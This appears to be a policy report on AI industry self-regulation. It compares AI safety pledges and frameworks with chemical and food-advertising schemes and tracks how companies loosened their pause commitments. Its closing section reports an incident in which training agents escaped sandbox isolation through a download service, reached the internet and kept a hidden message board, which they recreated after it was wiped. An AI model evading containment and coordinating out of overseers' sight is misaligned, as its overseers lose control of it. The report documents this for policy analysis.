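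In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result for accidents. They counted accidents over the same years that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had more of these accidents, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for which companies joined, the economists estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction.

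This effect is very large, and accepting it requires some faith in the correction. It implies that without Responsible Care the member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. The estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants instead gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership probably prevented some accidents, but it is hard to say how many.

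Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution because of the costs and benefits to companies. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and less legal liability, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. The programme encouraged that attention, since chief executives had to sign safety reports and faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings. Workers also had an interest in making the rules work. Cutting pollution, however, often requires new equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals, so a company that released less of them saved nothing. On this account, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest.

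Timing may also be part of the answer. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. The programme may have helped mainly while Bhopal was a recent memory, or companies outside it may have caught up.

### What compulsory certification changed

Responsible Care's trade association eventually added outside checks, approving compulsory third-party certification in 2002. From 2005, members had to obtain a certificate and renew it every three years. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings and the programme's defence that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

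Later studies give little support for that. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

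One likely reason is that the certificates covered management systems. An auditor could confirm that a plant had a pollution plan, staff to carry it out and a yearly review, even if the plant polluted as much as before. The external audits in the Joint Commitment could have the same weakness.

### Schemes that expel members

Certification only identifies the members that are breaking the rules. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not.

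This fits the theory well, but four programmes is a very small sample, and Lenox presents the explanation as speculation. The causation could also run the other way. A programme that starts with clean members can easily adopt a strict expulsion policy because it will rarely have to use it, whereas a trade association with many dirty members would have to expel companies that pay its dues.

A company that stays out of a scheme may still be careful. Lenox describes some companies as "loners" that take precautions but don't join. They may have their own system, or may not want outsiders to associate them with the scheme's worst members. If enough of them stay out, the average member looks even worse.

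### Who belongs to the AI schemes

AI pledges have small, partly overlapping memberships, and the industry has no equivalent of the chemical industry's trade association, which has well over a hundred members under one code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2023 signatories in the order they joined, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the Forum's six members as of mid-2025.

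| Company | 2023 White House commitments | Frontier Model Forum | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | No |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No |
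| xAI | No | No | Yes |

The Frontier Model Forum screens companies before they join, which ought to protect it from the worst adverse selection. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and the Forum looks for a proven commitment to safety. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms others on benchmarks or on assessments of dangerous capabilities. A careful company with a mediocre model therefore doesn't qualify. Screening applicants also can't deal with a member that becomes careless later.

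It is unclear whether there is adverse selection in the Joint Commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed testing incidents in the months before they signed, so they needed a good reputation more than usual. But a company that discloses an incident may be looking harder for incidents or be more honest about them, as Responsible Care's members may have reported their emissions more carefully. All three companies are also large and well known, and in the chemical industry such companies were more likely to join whatever their record.

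Expulsion would be harder to use as a sanction in AI than in the chemical industry. A chemical association with more than a hundred members can lose one without much harm to the scheme. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled OpenAI, it would lose one of the developers whose conduct matters most, and the remaining members would have less influence over OpenAI.

### Developers outside the schemes

No Chinese company appears in the table. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original 16 signatories. A company that answers mainly to Beijing gains little from a good reputation with the White House, so one shouldn't expect Chinese developers to join American pledges for the reasons American companies do.

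Some members of voluntary schemes, including Meta and Nvidia, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that signs a pledge can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. A pledge can affect what the developer tests before it publishes the weights, and whether it publishes them at all, but very little after that.

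In the chemical industry, the companies that stayed out of Responsible Care tended to be small or to make few chemicals. Lenox suspects that their absence didn't matter much to the scheme. A company with 1% of chemical production probably causes about 1% of the pollution. AI misuse differs because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models and use the least protected one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the strength of safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among leading models from four developers, and Google, a Forum member, made one of the two weaker models. Getting every developer to join would therefore not be enough unless joining also improved the weakest members' safeguards.

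Governments can put companies that stay out at a disadvantage. Lenox suggests favouring members in public contracts and permit decisions, but only if the scheme can show that its members comply. Otherwise the government would add to the reward that attracts bad companies. Contracts also give a government no influence over a developer that doesn't want to sell to it.

### Did joining change anything?

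The best evidence on the 2023 commitments comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The six Forum members took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%, and companies that signed earlier generally did better. Apple, the last to sign, came last with 13%.

Forum members may score better for reasons other than the Forum's influence. The companies that joined may already have been more careful, and they are also the ones for which the commitments make most sense. Wang and colleagues note that a promise to protect model weights suits a company that develops models better than one that mostly doesn't. The scores also depend on disclosure, so companies get no credit for measures they don't publish. Every company in the study had signed the commitments, so the study can't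 show how signatories differ from companies that never signed.

Measuring the effect of joining requires knowing what companies did beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Forum members now follow 75% of a list of safety practices and other developers follow 40%. If members followed 65% before they joined and the others followed 35% at that time, members gained 10 percentage points and the others gained 5. Membership could then explain only 5 points of the 35-point gap, and something else might explain those too.

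Companies signed the 2023 commitments in three waves, so researchers could test whether signing mattered by checking whether each group's conduct changed around the date it signed. They could also compare practices that the pledge covers with practices that it leaves out. If a company improved equally on both, it was probably becoming more careful in general.

Nobody has published the records needed to compare members of voluntary AI schemes with non-members. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, starting before the programme existed. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. An equivalent law for AI might require every frontier developer to report security breaches, escapes from test environments and skipped evaluations under common definitions. Wang and colleagues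 make the more modest proposal that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it.

Even with good records, six companies are too few for the statistical methods that economists used on thousands of chemical plants. Internal documents would probably be more informative. If a company had no outside auditor before September 2026 and its board minutes show that it hired one to meet the December deadline, the Joint Commitment very likely led it to do so. The commitment probably had no such effect on a company that renewed its contract with an evaluator it had used for years and began calling that evaluator its auditor.

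## How companies write and rewrite their own safety rules

A developer that signs a pledge still has to decide what the pledge requires. The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own danger levels, and the Joint Commitment leaves each to define its own controls. Most of the rules are therefore in the companies' safety frameworks, which the companies can change.

### The parts of a safety framework

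Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The company picks a few kinds of severe risk and, for each one, describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. It tests its models for that ability during development. If a model has it, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further, and some frameworks require it to stop if it can't.

The companies' lists of risks are short and similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with bad goals, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking caused most of the alarm in 2026. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI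 (2026) also published a separate framework for its legal obligations, but it still calls its voluntary framework the foundation of its approach.

A threshold describes the dangerous ability, usually in words rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. People can disagree about how much help is significant. Anthropic's models would cross its threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible reason. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, they would instead improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

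Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Google DeepMind, for instance, uses security levels from the research organisation RAND, and recommends level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it, because someone who stole such a model could use it to build stronger ones.

Someone then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the work of a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sets out how five companies make that decision:

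| Company | Who decides whether to go ahead | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision rests largely on a comparison with competitors |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
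| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated, though the board oversees compliance |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated |

The last part of a framework is the procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has to publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the changes, and the company doesn't have to announce them in advance.

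Some promises in a framework bind a company much more tightly than others. Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months," and anyone can check whether it does. It also writes that, outside a few listed situations, "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. The company can keep this promise by seriously considering a pause and deciding against it. Its published goals for improving its safeguards fall somewhere in between. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its own progress in public.

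### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI produced the most detailed study of these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. Six other signatories to the summit's commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

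The researchers based 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, weighted the criteria by importance, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

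Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Companies could improve a great deal by adopting promises that some competitor has already made. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company that copied all the best practices would score 75%. Risk committees and internal auditors are standard in banking, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent them. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

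Several weaknesses were common to nearly all the companies:

- No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of that is too high.
- Nine of the 12 scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored 10% at most. OpenAI's first framework had included a team for this.
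- Promises to pause were mostly discretionary. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".
- Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, made no mention of an internal audit of how they manage AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%.

The missing risk tolerance probably matters most. Suppose a company finds that its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model. Whether that is enough depends on how many people will try, how much damage each successful attempt would do and how much damage the company will accept. A company that never sets that last limit can call almost any result acceptable. The Joint Commitment's auditors will face the same problem.

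These scores measure documents, so a company with careful engineers but a vague framework would score badly. A company could also score well for promising audits even if it then hired a poor auditor. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers, perhaps because companies that don't build dangerous models can more easily make ambitious promises about them. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

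The benchmark is also demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should. Rankings also depend on what is measured. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, 21% to 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, whose ratings also cover conduct and research, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The findings about what the frameworks lack are more reliable than the total scores, because anyone can check a framework for an audit clause.

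### Measuring risk against competitors

Several companies judge a model's danger partly by comparing it with other companies' models. In the version of Meta's framework that SaferAI examined, the threshold for stopping applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave terrorists the same help as a rival's model would not meet it. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

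There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that explains how to build a weapon, a second company that withholds the same explanation protects few people and loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

But the comparison can hide a risk that the companies create together. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the danger from the other four, even though the danger comes entirely from the five releases. The clauses can also lower standards over time. If one company weakens its safeguards, the others may move down to just above its level. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can weaken its safeguards,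 but that limit drops if the other developer weakens its own further.

### The AI Safety Index and the retreat from pausing

SaferAI's study mostly describes frameworks at one moment. The AI Safety Index is more useful for tracking change because it comes out about twice a year and keeps most of its indicators the same. For the summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

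| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
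| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The grades are expert opinions, and the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves. It also has its own views, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators out of 37 don't explain the large gaps in the table, but a difference of a tenth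 of a point means very little.

Readers can check the index's finding about pauses against the documents, so it depends less on the grading. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger level. All four had also made such a pledge at Seoul.

### Old wording and new

Anthropic has made the clearest change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic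 dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

Since then, Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations, both of which concern what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
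- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic makes no promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which it can't tell whether one is. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing. This may well be the usual situation, because several developers are close together at the frontier and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

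Other companies made smaller changes that also loosened their rules. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of the frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI, both of which changed during the study:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: updating the safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
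| Google DeepMind: when AI speeds up AI research too much | Progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024 | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews the decision | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | It would notify them "immediately" | "We may notify" |

Google DeepMind added a clause allowing it to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risks with those of competitors' models. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Neither company published a clear justification for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because they were badly chosen or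 because its model had exceeded them.

Some revisions strengthen the rules. In April 2026 Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover more of the risks from misaligned models and from its own internal use of them. OpenAI's 2025 revision was mixed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it had a more sensible structure and dealt much better with misaligned models inside the company, but "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that companies need to track such risks long before they become problems.

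Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Other changes relaxed it. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard, meant for more dangerous models, didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This may be right, but changing a standard so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

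### Why the companies say they changed

Companies rewrite their safety rules partly for practical reasons, and a framework that never changed would be a bad sign in such a young field. Anthropic found that testing models every three months led staff to put frequency ahead of quality, so it switched to every six months. It also found that detailed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, because nobody knew in advance what those models would need. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the company's revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy as the result of more than two years of learning what worked and what didn't.

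Anthropic's main argument for giving up the unconditional pause was about competition. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on without them, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy.

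The argument is serious, and it is hard to fault a company for withdrawing a promise it no longer intends to keep. But the argument holds only if the company that stops is more careful than the ones that continue. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them stops. Gan's model, described earlier, also suggests that a company stopping alone would achieve something, although it doesn't cover the case where the most careful company drops out.

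Making restraint depend on what rivals do can be reasonable. In the repeated game described earlier, companies keep their promises because each would stop if the other cheated. But those companies start out restrained and stop only when they see cheating, whereas Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors takes effect only once it has strong evidence that they are all careful. When companies can't see what their rivals are doing, the strategy in the game keeps everyone restrained for the time being, while Anthropic's rule lets everyone carry on. Better inspection would therefore make Anthropic's promise much more valuable.

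One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues are less critical of how Anthropic did it, pointing out that it explained its reasoning at length, unlike the other companies they tracked. The institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all since said they could support a pause if other leading developers stopped too, though none has offered to stop first.

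### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

In August 2026, one of these thresholds became relevant. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

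On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before. It tightened its security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused only the internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

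This is some of the best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. OpenAI had written the threshold before any of its models came close to it, and when the test results came back, it told the public within a day and stopped some of its work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring also requires about 20% more computing.

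A company that reaches a threshold can decide a lot for itself. In this case, OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted them, chose the new controls and decided what work was allowed under them. It was under unusual public pressure to be cautious because the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for stronger safeguards. By then, Constantin reports, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

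### How food companies kept their promises

Even a company that keeps every promise may change little if it also defines the promise's terms. This happened with food advertising. In 2006, under pressure over childhood obesity, large American food companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Members promised to advertise only healthier products to children under 12, or not to advertise to them at all. Companies in Europe made a similar pledge the following year.

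*The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) reviewed research on such promises in several countries. Industry-sponsored reports found that companies followed their codes remarkably well, but peer-reviewed studies found that children still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food. Both could be right, because the industry counted breaches of its own rules and the academics counted advertisements.

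The rules applied to children's programming, which the American scheme came to define as programmes whose audience was at least 35% children under 12. Suppose a cartoon has 500,000 viewers, 60% of them children, and a family talent show has 10 million, 15% of them children. The rule covers the cartoon, which 300,000 children watch, but not the talent show, which 1.5 million children watch. A company could move its advertisements for sweets from the cartoon to the talent show, reach five times as many children and report full compliance.

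The companies also decided which foods were healthier. Until the end of 2013, each member of the American scheme used its own nutritional standards, and some sugary breakfast cereals qualified as healthier. *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) examined advertisements during children's programmes, where the pledge applied. In 2013, 80.5% of the foods advertised were in the least healthy of three categories, not a significant improvement on the period before the pledge. The researchers blamed weak nutritional standards and the companies that had never joined.

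Government rules can have the same fault. In 2007 Britain began to ban advertisements for less healthy food during programmes that particularly appealed to children. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, estimated that children then saw 37% fewer of these advertisements. But Adams and colleagues (2012) compared the advertisements children saw before and after the ban and found that the share promoting less healthy food had not fallen. Broadcasters mostly obeyed the ban, but children also watch programmes made for adults.

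AI companies have at least as much control over the definitions in their safety rules as over the rules themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. It said it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That choice is defensible, but the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic's promises to delay apply. Two months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was speeding up its own development. Under the policy, Anthropic itself judges whether progress has doubled, which is now a practical question.

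## What the rules leave out: training, testing and internal use

A company that writes its own safety rules also chooses which of its activities they cover. Until the autumn of 2026, the rules at most AI companies mainly covered releasing models. They barely covered, or left out, training runs, test environments and internal deployment (a company's use of a model for its own work). The most serious incidents of 2026 began in these areas.

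When most companies leave out the same risk for the same reason, they have a shared blind spot, whereas an omission at one company may just be an oversight. Comparing the companies won't reveal a shared blind spot, because none of them looks worse than the others. In AI, two likely causes are that companies work hardest on what outsiders measure and that they copy one another.

### Effort goes into what outsiders measure

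In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it but can also take effort away from the other tasks.

Suppose a company's safety team divides its day between visible work, such as checking that a released model refuses dangerous requests, and hidden work, such as checking that test environments are cut off from the internet. On a flat salary, the team works 8 hours and doesn't mind how it splits them, so when management asks for an even split, it gets 4 hours of each. Both kinds of work are necessary, so protection can be measured by multiplying the hours of each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16.

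Now the company adds a bonus of 2 units for each hour of visible work, the only kind it can count. If working *t* hours causes (*t* − 8)²/2 units of tiredness, tiredness rises at a rate of *t* − 8 units per hour, and the team stops when this rate equals the bonus, at 10 hours. It spends all 10 on visible work, because hidden work is just as tiring and earns no bonus. Protection falls from 16 to 10 × 0 = 0, although the team works longer than before and does more than twice as much visible work.

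Real safety teams don't neglect hidden work so completely, because many of their members care about it for its own sake and a bad enough failure eventually becomes public. But the model explains how rewarding safety work can make a company less safe. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an employer can't measure an important task, it may do better to pay a flat salary with no bonus. AI companies can't easily take that advice, because much of the reward for their safety work comes from outside, in the form of good press, high scores in safety rankings and customers who compare published policies. The alternative is to make the hidden work easier to measure.

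### Copied rules have the same gaps

Suppose six companies each have a reviewer with a 30% chance of missing a particular hazard. Any company that spots it can warn the rest, so the worst case is that all six miss it. The chance of that is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, if the reviewers judge independently, but it rises to 30% if they all work from one checklist that has a 30% chance of omitting the hazard.

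Real companies are somewhere in between. If three reviewers share one checklist and three share another, the chance that all six miss the hazard is 0.3², or 9%, so six reviewers are no better than two independent ones. If the reviewers judge independently 90% of the time and follow a common checklist the other 10%, the chance is 0.9 × 0.0007 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. That is 42 times the risk with full independence, and nearly all of it comes from the times they follow the common checklist.

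A shared checklist can still be worth having. If it cuts each company's chance of missing a hazard from 30% to 10%, every company is safer against most hazards. But when the checklist omits a hazard, all six companies miss it.

AI companies have plenty of opportunities to copy each other. The Frontier Model Forum drafts common practices for its members, and most safety frameworks grew out of the same agreement in Seoul. Safety researchers also move between a small number of organisations. Of three whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, one had worked at Anthropic, another had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the third was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). This movement spreads good ideas, but it also means that many people at different companies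 learned the job the same way.

A company could protect itself by looking for risks that aren't on the usual list. In SaferAI's study, nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on this.

### What the 2023 commitments left out

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments partly tests the first cause. Each of its 30 indicators is an excerpt from the commitments, and companies got credit only for what they had published.

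Companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights. That commitment covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three, so at most five had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

This is roughly what one would expect if companies put their effort into what outsiders can see. However, a company may have scored zero only because it published nothing on the subject. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing. A company with excellent security may also prefer not to describe it to people who want to steal from it. The 17% therefore measures how much outsiders could check, and does not show that 11 companies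 left their models unprotected.

Seven of the 30 indicators used to score companies on the commitments cover public reports on a model's abilities, limits and risks, and four cover identifying AI-generated content. None covers isolating a model during tests, monitoring it during training or controlling what it does in the company's own work, so a company could have scored 100% without doing any of these.

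Companies have published more since the study's evidence ended in December 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, now tie security standards for model weights to the danger levels in their frameworks. But protecting weights is mostly meant to prevent theft, and the trouble in 2026 came from models escaping.

### Why internal use matters

AI companies use their newest models to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. They often start months before a release, and they never release some models. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that a company handing much of its AI research to AI systems could lose control of them before anyone outside knew they existed, and that a small group inside the company could gain great power without governments noticing.

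A model can behave very differently for staff than for customers, even with identical weights, because the released version comes with standing instructions, filters and other software that restrict what it does. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise computer systems when trying to solve hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. So a journalist who tests the public product may learn very little about how the same model behaves inside the company.

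Tests before internal use can help, but they miss some problems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Some problems arise only in long tasks on networked computers, and such tasks are hard to reproduce in a day. The Institute concludes that companies should widen access in stages, monitor models continuously and keep renewing the models' permission to operate, instead of relying mainly on a test beforehand.

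Some frameworks, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, have begun to cover internal use. But these provisions mostly concern models that staff use in their work, and a company may not consider a model "deployed" while still training or testing it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It was an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI was training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and the training strengthens whatever scores well.

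OpenAI ran its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access, but they could download software through an internal service that did. From May 2026, agents exploited this service to get onto the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed both in late May.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents using the improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents generated so much traffic that the download service failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the failure didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July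 the agents had made a new one.

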